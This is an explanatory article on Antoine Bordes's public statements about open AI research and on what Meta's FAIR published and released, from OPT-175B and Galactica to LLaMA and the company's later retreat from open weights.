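# Antoine Bordes and open AI research at Meta's FAIR

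## What Bordes said in public about open research

Antoine Bordes is a French computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples. He spent nine years at FAIR, the fundamental AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta), and helped to run it from about 2020 until early 2023, when he left for the European defence company Helsing. FAIR, one of the laboratories best known for openness, published most of its research and much of its code, and Meta later released language models that people outside the company could download and alter. Few statements by Bordes on openness are on record, and his senior post at FAIR does not show how far he argued for it himself.

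### Career and laboratory

Bordes took his doctorate in Paris in 2010. According to his speaker biography from AMLD (2019), a machine-learning conference in Lausanne, it won him a prize from the French Association for Artificial Intelligence and another from the French armaments agency. He then worked as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and as a staff researcher for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at a laboratory in Compiègne. He joined Facebook in 2014 and that year co-wrote a paper on memory networks, which store facts and look them up to answer questions. According to a history of FAIR that Facebook published in December 2018, the system was given a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings* in a test and correctly placed Frodo in the Shire and the ring in Mount Doom at the end of the story.

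Facebook founded FAIR in 2013 and opened its Paris branch in June 2015. Florent Perronnin headed the branch when it opened, according to Technologie (2016), a French teaching journal, and Bordes was its director by January 2018. Bordes later led the whole laboratory with Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University. He probably took up that post around the beginning of 2020, since AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes* (2025), a conference biography, lists nine years at FAIR, "the last 3 years as FAIR's co-managing director", and Helsing announced his arrival in March 2023. An internal announcement that Meta published in June 2022 still named Pineau, Bordes and Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, as the laboratory's leaders. Pineau took charge of all Meta's AI research in March 2023, according to Hemmadi's *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta* (2025).

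FAIR was committed to openness before Bordes made any statement about it. When the Paris branch opened, Facebook (2015) announced a collaboration with INRIA, a French public research institute, and said that what it called an open model would bring more innovation, mutual review and faster progress for everyone. In the 2018 history Facebook described FAIR's founding aim as progress "through open research for the benefit of all". FAIR's teams released their code, data sets and tools "where possible", which left the company room to hold things back. Facebook (2018) said that many FAIR researchers split their time between the laboratory and a university, and continued to teach and publish. Pineau later said on MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908* that FAIR had kept to open research "since day one".

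### What the terms mean

Open research, or open science, is the practice of publishing methods and results, and sharing code, data or models, so that others can check the work and build on it. Asterès (2025), a French consultancy that assessed FAIR's impact, instead uses "open science" for publishing papers and "open source" for releasing software, data sets and models. Programmers use "open source" more strictly, for software that anyone may use, study, change and share. FAISS, a FAIR library that searches large collections for similar items, clearly fits this stricter definition, but trained models are harder to classify.

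The difficulty is that a model consists of both code and weights. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors on its examples. The code may run to a few thousand lines, while the weights may number in the billions and cost millions of dollars to compute. Someone who has the weights can run the model immediately and alter it without asking its maker, but someone who has only the code must pay to train it again.

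A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights. The download often comes with licence conditions and usually without the training data. Companies commonly call such models open source, but critics object that a licence may forbid some uses and that nobody can fully study a model whose training data remain secret. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on medical reports, and someone else could fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

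Reproducibility is the ability of others to obtain a paper's results from its description, code and data. With open weights alone, an outsider can check how the finished model behaves but cannot repeat the training, which also requires the data and the training code. Meta's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* argued for this wider standard on the grounds that a field needs practices that let others verify its findings if it is to count as a science, and that verification makes the field more open and speeds it up.

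### The 2018 statement and the 2019 interview

In January 2018, Facebook was about to spend €10 million on its Paris laboratory and double the number of researchers there to 60 over five years. Bordes, the laboratory's director, told the Financial Times that month that the company had chosen France for its excellence in the field. Business Insider, in *Facebook is planning to spend €10 million expanding its artificial intelligence centre*, and Fortune (2018) both quoted him as wanting "to contribute to the resources necessary to accelerate research in France". The plan also included a donation to the French government's open data programme, but Bordes's quoted remarks do not mention the donation or publishing.

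In July 2019, about half a year before the co-leadership began, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist interviewed Bordes as Facebook's director of AI research. His main argument in *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019) was that companies that fund only research tied to their products will miss new opportunities. He gave the example of robotics, which Facebook studied despite having no robotics business. If the field came to matter in a few years, he said, the company could enter early.

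Several projects Bordes described were similarly long-term. His team had built a test of whether machines understand intuitive physics, the sense infants acquire in their first months that an unsupported bottle will fall. He also wanted software that could do 99% of its learning without human labels. In one exercise, the software tried to restore the colours of a photograph that had been converted to black and white, then checked its answer against the original. To succeed, it had to work out which part of the picture was sky and which was sand. Bordes said that after enough such exercises, the software might learn to recognise a cat from a dozen labelled photographs, whereas existing methods needed tens of thousands.

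His remark on openness came at the end. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that one of the best things about "the project" was that it was pure science and nobody had to know what it was for. He also said the research was out and written in open code, so perhaps a startup could use it one day. The article does not make clear which project he meant, but he may have meant machine translation from unrelated texts, which he had explained earlier. The program looks for groups of words that are related in similar ways in both languages, makes crude translations from them, and improves by translating back and checking whether the result makes sense. FAIR had already shared software in this area in 2017, when Facebook released MUSE, an open-source library that could build a bilingual dictionary without parallel texts.

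The claims for research without a product in view and for open code are independent. A company could fund research with no known use and keep it all secret, which would preserve its head start if a use appeared. Publishing gives away part of that head start, since the startup might develop the use first. Bordes evidently counted the startup as a gain, but in the published interview he did not explain why a company should accept the loss.

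In a 2020 interview with The Next Web, LeCun gave business reasons for open research. He said that scientists care about their influence on other scientists, so the best of them will not join a laboratory that forbids them to talk about their work. He was not worried about rivals either, because Facebook could use a technique across its own services, while another company would find it much harder to use the same technique against Facebook. The 2019 interview does not show whether Bordes shared these views.

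The remark also covers only code. FAIR had by then released some trained models as well, including those that accompanied its translation toolkit fairseq, but Bordes did not discuss model weights or say what he would withhold. The AI company OpenAI had started a public debate on that question in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The debate does not come up in the published interview, and one sentence about startups is too little evidence to infer his view on it.

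### The deepfake argument

Bordes did take up one kind of harm in the interview: deepfakes, video or audio clips that software has altered so that people appear to say or do things they never did. He thought that the best way to fight them was to teach machines to make them. He and his colleagues had realised, he told Calcalist, that a program able to make deepfakes can also spot them, and he compared this to a poison that can serve to make an antidote. He added a reason to expect success. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

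1. Software that can produce deepfakes can also identify them.
2. Every program that makes deepfakes leaves digital traces in its output, and other programs can detect those traces.
3. So researchers who learn to make deepfakes thereby learn to detect them.
4. So deepfakes will soon cease to be a problem.

Making fake images and detecting them are technically linked, because training a generative adversarial network (GAN) produces both a generator and a detector. Researchers in Montreal introduced GANs in 2014, and Facebook explained them as a contest between two networks. The generator produces images from random numbers, the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other.

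But the same contest trains the generator to remove whatever the detector relies on. Suppose a detector sees real and generated images in equal numbers. For a given image *x*, let *r(x)* be the probability that it occurs among the real images and *g(x)* the probability that the generator produces it. The best possible detector then puts the chance that *x* is real at *r(x)* / (*r(x)* + *g(x)*). If the generator imitates the real images perfectly, *g* equals *r*, the fraction is one half for every image, and the detector can only guess. In an opinion paper, the French research institute b-com concluded that each new detector gives forgers something to train against, and that no detector had yet avoided this problem. The paper offers no measurements, and the perfect generator is a theoretical limit. Facebook acknowledged that GANs are hard to tune and often fail to converge, so real generators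 can leave flaws in their images.

Later work at Facebook supported Bordes's point about traces. In June 2021, Facebook researchers Tal Hassner and Xi Yin, with colleagues at Michigan State University, presented software that analysed a deepfake image to work out how it was made and where it came from (The Star, *Facebook AI software able to dig up origins of deepfake images*, 2021). Deepfakes of that period did carry traces of how they were made, but it was a separate question whether a detector would recognise the traces left by a program it had not been trained on.

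Facebook had by then tested that on a large scale. Its Deepfake Detection Challenge, announced two months after the interview, came close to what Bordes had described. The company filmed hired actors, altered many of the videos with several face-swapping techniques, and gave contestants more than 100,000 clips to train detectors on. It scored the entries first on a public test set and then on 10,000 clips that no contestant had seen, some of them taken from the internet. Half the clips in each test were fakes, so guessing would score about 50%. According to Facebook's announcement of the results in June 2020, 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The best model on the public set reached 82.56% accuracy. The winner on the unseen clips, which had ranked fourth on the public set, reached 65.18%.

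Making fakes had helped the contestants catch similar fakes, but it helped much less with fakes from elsewhere, which are the ones a platform has to deal with. A year later, Fortune (2021) still called reliable detection software elusive, although trained forensic examiners could often spot a fake by close inspection.

Tests on newer forgeries also count against Bordes's forecast that the problem would soon go away. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A measure of how reliably the detectors ranked fakes as more suspicious than genuine items fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with older tests. Fine-tuning the detectors on the new material improved them, which supports Bordes's advice to study how fakes look, but they still fell short of human forensic analysts.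 His advice has therefore held up better than his forecast, which required detectors to keep up with forgeries they had not been trained on.

The argument also supports openness less than it may seem to, because it is a case for building deepfake generators in a laboratory, which could then publish only the detector, or nothing. Publishing the generator would let more people train detectors on its output, but it would also give forgers a working tool. If the laboratory published the detector, every platform could use it, but forgers could practise against it. Bordes did not weigh any of these choices in the interview.

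### From the co-leadership to Helsing

Statements by Bordes on openness from the years when he led FAIR with Pineau are hard to find. Meta's page for the Paris laboratory's online fifth-anniversary event, in June 2020, lists no speakers. Facebook's programme for the sixth anniversary, on 30 June 2021, gives Bordes ten minutes to speak about the past year at FAIR and its recent achievements. It lists him as "Co-Director of FAIR Accel" without explaining the title. The invitation repeats the phrase about open research for the benefit of all, but the organisers wrote it, and the programme does not record what Bordes said.

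Bordes left Meta in early 2023. On 15 March, Helsing (2023), which makes AI software for European armed forces, announced that he would lead its AI researchers. In his statement, he said it was urgent for European democracies to lead in defence technology and described ethical military AI as a challenge "that we as open societies must master". "Open" here refers to a political system, not to publishing. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Executive Joins European Defense Startup to Develop AI* (2023), he also called the outbreak of war in Ukraine "a big driver". Neither account reports him citing FAIR's publication policy as a reason for leaving or for regret.

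Bordes came a little closer to discussing open research in Dubai in 2025, when he described the field's history as an academic phase, after which large technology companies put the results to commercial use. Prickett (2025), in *Intelligent Defense and the AI Revolution*, quotes him describing FAIR's part in the academic phase as "papers, university collaborations, establishing core principles". The quote describes open research but does not defend it. Writing on a data-storage company's blog, Prickett also credits his team with Meta's LLaMA language models, but does not quote him on them. On regulation, he asked for clear rules that stay stable for five to ten years, because it is very hard to adapt rules to something that changes every month and stable ones give builders the confidence to build. In the published remarks, he did not say whether such rules should restrict the release of models.

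By June 2026 Bordes was Helsing's chief scientific officer, and he spoke to first-year students at an engineering school outside Paris. École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our* (2026) reports that he wanted humans to keep the decision to open fire and warned Europe against depending on countries that do not share its values. He also said Helsing reserves the right to choose which countries it works with, a position on who may have a defence company's products. The school's report contains nothing from him on whether researchers should publish their methods, code or weights.

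## What FAIR published, released and held back from 2020 to early 2023

Bordes said little in public about openness while he co-led FAIR, so the laboratory's releases are a better guide to what open research meant there. They are indirect evidence about Bordes himself, because he shared the leadership with Pineau and LeCun, and LeCun had made openness the rule before Bordes arrived. One paper does connect him with a particular release, the large language model OPT-175B, which Meta made available to researchers in May 2022. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) thanked Bordes, Pineau and eleven other named people "for supporting this project internally". The acknowledgement does not specify the support, which could have been staff, computing time or an argument for sharing the model.

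### The reorganisation of June 2022

A month after the OPT release, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, broke up the company's central AI organisation. Meta had found it hard to build AI deeply into its products with a central organisation, so he moved most of the teams into the product groups. FAIR stayed together but became part of Reality Labs Research, in the division that builds virtual-reality headsets. Its initials now stood for Fundamental AI Research, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI research becomes part of Metaverse's Reality Labs division*.

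Bosworth wrote that FAIR would keep its charter and still pursue breakthroughs through "research excellence, open science, and broad collaboration". He named Bordes, Pineau and LeCun as its leaders. He also put Pineau in charge of a new group that would evaluate AI progress across the company, and announced no comparable role for Bordes.

The charter committed FAIR to open science without defining it. Bosworth's announcement contains no rule on whether the laboratory should share code, data or weights, or on what terms. Releases continued after the move, with protein models in August and November 2022 and a language model for scientists in November, but their terms differed widely.

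### How Pineau and her co-authors pursued reproducibility

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what it takes to check a result in machine learning. It describes a programme that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, introduced in 2019, and counts the results. Pineau helped to run the programme just before the co-leadership began. The paper's eight authors came from universities and from Facebook, Google, Yahoo and Apple, and Bordes was not among them.

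The paper listed missing data, missing or faulty code, vague descriptions of the training and selective reporting among the common reasons for failing to reproduce a result. It also cited an earlier attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Authors who trusted their own results may have been more willing to help, but the gap also suggests that many papers left out something essential.

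The programme worked in three steps:

1. Authors answered a checklist when they submitted a paper in May 2019, and those with accepted papers answered it again for the final version in October. It asked, for example, whether they had described the algorithm clearly and how they had run the experiments.
2. The conference expected authors of accepted papers with new algorithms to share their code by the final version, but did not require it.
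3. From 31 October, volunteers chose accepted papers, tried to reproduce them and published reports on what they found.

The conference received 6,743 submissions. Researchers said they had clearly described their method in 97% of them and defined the measures they reported in 87%. For 36%, they judged that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply. The checklist recorded only what researchers said about their own papers, and 34% of reviewers found the answers useful.

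The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Authors from companies often left the code out at first and supplied it later. In 5,298 cases, reviewers noted that a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In the reproduction challenge, participants from 73 institutions, 63 of them universities, took on 173 papers, 92% more than in the previous challenge, held for another conference earlier that year. Reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Participation was highest where professors had made the challenge a final course project.

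All of these figures measure activity, and Pineau and colleagues wrote that they did not yet have conclusive evidence of any effect on the papers' quality. Papers that came with code received higher scores from reviewers, but that may be because careful authors are more likely both to write good papers and to share their code.

Pineau and her co-authors also recorded the objections they had heard. Some data are confidential, some software belongs to a company, and outsiders who rerun faulty code will repeat its mistakes. Another objection was that some experiments need so much computing power that few people could repeat them even with the code and data. They replied that other teams had reproduced two large systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months. That reply was less convincing for the language models that followed. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion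 weights, in 2020, and Meta, one of the richest companies in the field, published its replication two years later. For most researchers, the only practical way to study a model of that size was to get the weights from someone who had already paid to train it.

### OPT-175B

Meta's replication was OPT, short for Open Pretrained Transformer. The paper lists the team's affiliation as Meta AI, the company's wider AI organisation, which then included FAIR. The team trained nine models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public data sets. The smaller models let researchers study how behaviour changes with size alone.

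Anyone could download the models up to 66 billion weights. Meta gated access to the largest, releasing it only to applicants it approved. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited applications from academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) covered every size and permitted only noncommercial research, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice. The licence forbade military uses, surveillance and biometric processing, so Helsing could not have used the models for its defence work after Bordes moved there.

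The code had fewer restrictions, since most of it came under the MIT licence, according to GitHub's *Metaseq*. It included software for both training and running the model. The team also published its logbook, which MIT Technology Review's *Meta has built a massive new language AI* (2022) described as more than 100 pages of notes on every bug, crash and restart between October 2021 and January 2022.

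The logbook mattered because the training did not follow a fixed procedure. The team used 992 Nvidia A100 processors, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. At times the model's errors began to grow, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, reduced the size of each adjustment to the weights and resumed training. Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect of each change separately, because that would have required many more expensive runs. A normal paper would have left out most of these details. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist who works on language models, thought such notes might be more useful to researchers than the model itself, according to UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*.

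OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did worse on three. With worked examples it lagged, though the gap varied greatly between tasks. Meta estimated the carbon emissions from training at 75 tonnes, compared with 500 for GPT-3, but including trial runs and downtime brought Meta's estimate to about twice the 75 tonnes.

OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements, but it scored worse on a test of social stereotypes (69.5 against 67.2, where a higher score means more bias) and was more likely to continue a text with toxic language. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data explained both its skill at spotting such language and its tendency to produce it. They had chosen not to apply known remedies, because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3,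 and they considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

By late July 2022 Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for the largest model. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reported that Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. That is about one grant for every seven requests, although the company was still admitting people gradually and may have counted several requests from one institution. Staff checked each application by hand and favored applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their plans in detail. These rules made misuse less likely, but they also gave lower priority to independent researchers and newcomers.

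Approved researchers still needed the hardware to run the model. Meta AI said its code could run OPT-175B on "only" 16 Nvidia V100 processors, far fewer than training required but still more than many university groups had to spare. IEEE Spectrum's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) noted doubts about how many researchers would benefit. It also quoted Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-source group EleutherAI, who praised the logbook as unprecedented but said the conditions on the model meant the release "falls short of truly open".

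### Pineau's case for release and Mitchell's objection

Pineau made the public case for sharing OPT. She told IEEE Spectrum that researchers could build translation systems or chatbots on the model without paying to train their own. She also wanted them to "pull it apart" and find its flaws, which she thought was work for the wider research community, outside closed laboratories. She told MIT Technology Review that many at Meta AI had worked in universities and knew how far universities had fallen behind companies in the ability to build such models. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of language models, applauded the transparency.

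Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned that OPT would generate harmful content both by itself and "through downstream applications that researchers build on top of it", according to the language-industry publication Slator. Pineau accepted that the release carried "a non-zero risk in terms of harm" and said that she had discussed many times how best to handle it. But she rejected withholding a model merely because it might be dangerous, which she called "not a research mindset". She said the discussion needs many voices because people around the world disagree about what speech is acceptable.

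Pineau's reply works as an argument against withholding the model altogether, but Mitchell did not propose that in the remark quoted. Mitchell was concerned about what happens after release, and Meta's own toxicity tests supported that concern. Screening applicants cannot control what their software later writes. The ban on commercial and production use did limit how many people such software could reach, as long as licensees obeyed the ban. As Meta AI argued, researchers without direct access to a model can do little to design ways of detecting and reducing its harms, so keeping them out leaves that work to the few companies able to build one. By gating access, Meta tried to get outside scrutiny at a lower risk. Meta therefore did treat possible harm as a reason to restrict a model, even though Pineau rejected it as a reason to keep one secret.

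### Galactica and the ESM-2 protein models

Meta released its next large language model with less caution. Its Papers with Code team released Galactica, a model for scientists, in November 2022. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team trained the model on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers, and hoped it would summarise literature, suggest citations and annotate proteins. The team also used it to help write the paper's abstract. On recalling equations, it scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. The largest version had 120 billion weights, and Meta let anyone download them for noncommercial use.

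It also put a demonstration online for three days. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that users found that Galactica produced plausible text that was factually wrong and sometimes offensive, and that Meta withdrew the demonstration on 17 November. Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B*, the documentation that accompanies the weights, warns that the model often invents things, especially about less cited topics, and that good training data do not prevent this. Pineau later told VentureBeat that Meta had misjudged people's expectations. She said that Meta had meant Galactica as a research project but people took it for a product that would write their papers, and that Meta had not supplied a guide to responsible use.

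Meta withdrew only the demonstration. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the code remained available, and the weights are still online. Anyone with suitable hardware could therefore still generate false science, but sceptical scientists with only a laptop lost the easiest way to test the model. The withdrawal did protect casual users from being misled, which was Pineau's stated reason for it. LeCun later blamed the hostile reaction for Meta's decision to make people apply for access to its next language model, LLaMA.

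FAIR's protein models were much less controversial. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. FAIR trained ESM-2 to fill in letters hidden from millions of natural sequences. To do this well, the model had to learn which positions tend to change together during evolution, and these positions often touch in the folded protein. A companion program, ESMFold, used what ESM-2 had learned to predict the shape directly. Meta AI's *ESM Metagenomic Atlas* (2022) reported that ESMFold ran up to 60 times faster than existing methods and predicted more than 600 million structures in two weeks on about 2,000 processors.

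FAIR had already released the weights of earlier models in this series, including several in 2020 and 2021. It offered all six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion weights, as direct downloads, according to Facebook AI Research's *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*. The MIT licence on the code allows commercial use. Meta also published the database of predicted structures and argued that working openly is important when research spans so many disciplines.

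| Release (2022) | Paper | Code | Data | Weights | Licence | Who could obtain the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May | Yes | For training and running, plus logbook | Public data sets, listed in the paper | Yes | Noncommercial research; most code MIT | Approved applicants; anyone for the smaller OPT models |
| ESM-2, August | Yes | For running | Public protein database | Yes, all sizes | MIT | Anyone |
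| Galactica, November | Yes | For running | Sources described in the paper | Yes, all sizes | Noncommercial (CC BY-NC 4.0); code Apache 2.0 | Anyone |

OPT-175B was the hardest model to obtain, but it came with the fullest account of its training. Researchers who wanted to learn how to build a large model would have gained most from the OPT code and logbook, even without the weights, while ESM-2 was more useful to biologists who wanted a working tool. Facebook AI Research referred users who wanted to train a model like ESM-2 from scratch to fairseq, its separate toolkit.

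Researchers outside FAIR tested its protein work. In May 2026, Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reported that Martin Steinegger's group at Seoul National University had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at predicting unusual structures. By then Alex Rives, a leading author on the FAIR papers, was head of science at Biohub, a biomedical institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded. His team there released a successor, ESMFold2, with no restriction on commercial use.

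### What the company gained

In TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), LeCun said that the best scientists will not join a secretive laboratory and argued that secrecy would gain Facebook little. He said Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of Google on any technique. The company's main problem, he said, was that nobody yet had the science for the products it wanted to build, so it benefited when the whole field advanced. TNW added that openness let Facebook influence what other researchers worked on.

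Pineau's own career supports the point about recruitment. Slator quoted her as saying that she was at Meta because of open science and "wouldn't be here on any other terms". Observers saw similar motives in the OPT release. The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* predicted that it would improve Meta's standing with young AI scientists, who were scarce. *GPT-Free*, a commentary on the release, also described it as a shot at OpenAI and a public-spirited gesture at a time when critics were blaming Meta for spreading hatred and misinformation.

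These motives do not make the scientific reasons insincere, and for much of FAIR's work both led to the same decision. But Meta released more than recruitment required. Scientists can build a reputation on papers and talks without publishing a crash log, or test results that make their model look worse than a rival's. Those parts of the OPT release fit Pineau's argument for scrutiny better, although they also earned Meta praise.

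The licences are harder to interpret. Meta said it restricted OPT to noncommercial use to prevent misuse, but the restriction also stopped competitors from selling products based on the model. As the owner, Meta was not bound by it, and Pineau acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that there was a lot of interest within the company in using OPT commercially. ESM-2 presented less of a conflict, because Meta, a social media company, gave up little by letting drug makers use its protein models.

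LeCun's argument that rivals could do little with Facebook's research also depended on Facebook making its money from its own services. The argument would be weaker for a model that a company could sell directly, as OpenAI was already doing with GPT-3.

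## How Meta moved from research releases to open weights, and what followed

### LLaMA and the leak

On 24 February 2023, three months after Galactica, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as part of the company's commitment to open science and argued that smaller, stronger models would help researchers who lack large computers. As with OPT-175B, the licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta approved applicants one by one.

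In early March, about a week after Meta began offering LLaMA's weights to approved applicants, someone posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where anyone could copy them. Meta could still turn applicants away, but it could not recall the copies. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that the leak had revived the argument over open and closed research. Researchers at Stanford soon fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca, which, according to a copy of Wikipedia at iiab.live, matched one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models at modest cost.

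Helsing announced Bordes's appointment on 15 March, 19 days after the release and less than two weeks after the leak. Companies seldom recruit a head of research in under two weeks, so he had probably decided to leave before the weights leaked.

In a later profile, Prickett credits Bordes's team with LLaMA, which is fair if "team" means the whole laboratory. Pineau counted LLaMA among FAIR's releases, and Bordes must have been co-leading FAIR during at least part of the work. But he is not among the paper's 14 authors, and no participant describes him choosing the licence or arguing for the release, so his known connection to LLaMA is as a manager.

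### Llama 2 and the decision to allow commercial use

In a June 2026 conversation on Dailymotion, LeCun described how Llama 2 came to have looser terms than the first LLaMA, which he called "not really open". He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and about 40 other leaders debated every week whether to open the new model. LeCun and Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for it, and Zuckerberg eventually agreed and asked them to work out how. LeCun was recalling events from three years earlier in which he had taken a side, but his account fits Pineau's statement in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that "all of Meta leaned into our open source strategy" for Llama 2. The debates followed LLaMA's release, so Bordes had already left before most or all of them took place.

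Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, with up to 70 billion weights. Businesses could use it free of charge, whereas the licences for OPT and LLaMA had ruled out commercial use. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, but this affected almost no one except Meta's largest competitors. Nobody could use the model's output to improve a rival language model, and a policy listed other forbidden uses.

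Meta also disclosed less about how it trained Llama 2. The LLaMA paper had named its data sources and the share of each, and the OPT team had published its logbook. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Outsiders could do more with Llama 2 than with OPT, but learn less from it about how to build such a model. Startups gained most from the change, and LeCun said many of them would not have been possible without it.

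### Zuckerberg's reasons and the researchers' reasons

Zuckerberg made his case in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Some of his reasons overlap with those Bordes and Pineau gave for open research, but he often used them for a different purpose.

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue", as quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*. He also expected competition to stay so fierce that Meta would not lose much of a lead by giving away any one model, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Pineau made a similar point to MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024, saying that the power of Meta's products comes from the people who use them and not from "a secret sauce about AI". These claims about competition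 explain only why Meta loses little by being open. In 2019, Bordes had welcomed the idea that a startup might use FAIR's code, but he left open what the company might lose by sharing it.

Pineau and Zuckerberg both wanted outsiders to build on the models. Pineau described researchers who find flaws, adapt Llama to new languages, and contribute test data and ways to speed up training, all of which improve the next version. Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become the industry standard so that Meta would not have to depend on a competitor's AI. He complained in the letter that Apple's rules had constrained what Meta could build for phones, and he wanted to avoid the same problem with AI. Bordes's startup is nearer to Pineau's examples, although he did not mention any benefit to Facebook.

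Pineau also had a scientific reason for openness. She said a team sets itself a higher standard from the start when it knows the world will inspect its data, methods and tests. This is a good argument for publishing papers, code and data, but a weaker one for a release like Llama 2, where outsiders could test the model but not inspect the training data.

Zuckerberg's political argument was that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future". In 2022, Pineau had worried about a similar imbalance between companies and universities, but her remedy was to let scientists study the models, while Zuckerberg's claim is about who controls the technology. His claim may be right, and it also suited Meta, since those few companies were its competitors.

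On safety, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. Bordes's argument about deepfakes also involved using an attacker's tool for defence, but it depended on defenders understanding the forgeries rather than having more computing power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied in Time that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama against their own people. This is the weakest point in Zuckerberg's argument, because greater computing power helps whoever has it, whatever their intentions.

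Pineau also distinguished between research models and product models, which Zuckerberg did not. She said Meta often released its research models, but not necessarily the models running in its products, because that could expose the company to attacks. Llama fell into both categories, since it began as research and later powered Meta's assistant.

### Whether Llama is open source

Meta called Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects the label. At a Paris technology fair in June 2025, the initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, said that an open-source AI system must come with its weights, its training code and, where possible, its data. He also objected that Llama's licence shut out Europeans, according to the initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025). That restriction covered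 the Llama models that handle images as well as text, including all of Llama 4. People and companies based in the European Union received no licence to build with these models, although they could use products that others had built with them.

Laurent Solly, Meta's vice-president for Europe, sat on the same panel. He cited FAIR's Paris laboratory, Llama and PyTorch (Meta's widely used toolkit for building neural networks) as proof of the company's commitment. He also said that the meaning of open source in AI was still under debate.

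Meta has a point about the training data. A programmer cannot easily change a program without its source code, but a developer can fine-tune a model without seeing the data. The definition of open-source software therefore does not settle how much of what went into a model a company must share. It does rule out licences that exclude groups of people or kinds of use, and Llama's licence excluded both, so "open weights" is a more accurate term than "open source".

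### The retreat of 2025

In the 2024 interview, Pineau said that Zuckerberg strongly supported releasing models and that she did not expect that to end very soon. On 1 April 2025, she announced that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years. Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) quotes her statement. It mentions the accelerating AI race and Meta's "next chapter" but no disagreement over openness.

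Meta released Llama 4 within days, with downloadable weights, but the model disappointed many developers. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and gathered its own AI work in a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the end of July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, though he still promised to release some work.

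He gave safety as the reason. But the business case of 2024 was also weakening, because it assumed that Meta did not sell access to its models. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, without releasing its weights. *Life After Llama*, a commentary on the launch, noted that Meta was offering selected customers a way to connect their own software to the model, which put Meta in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business clients. Meta has not said how much this influenced its decision.

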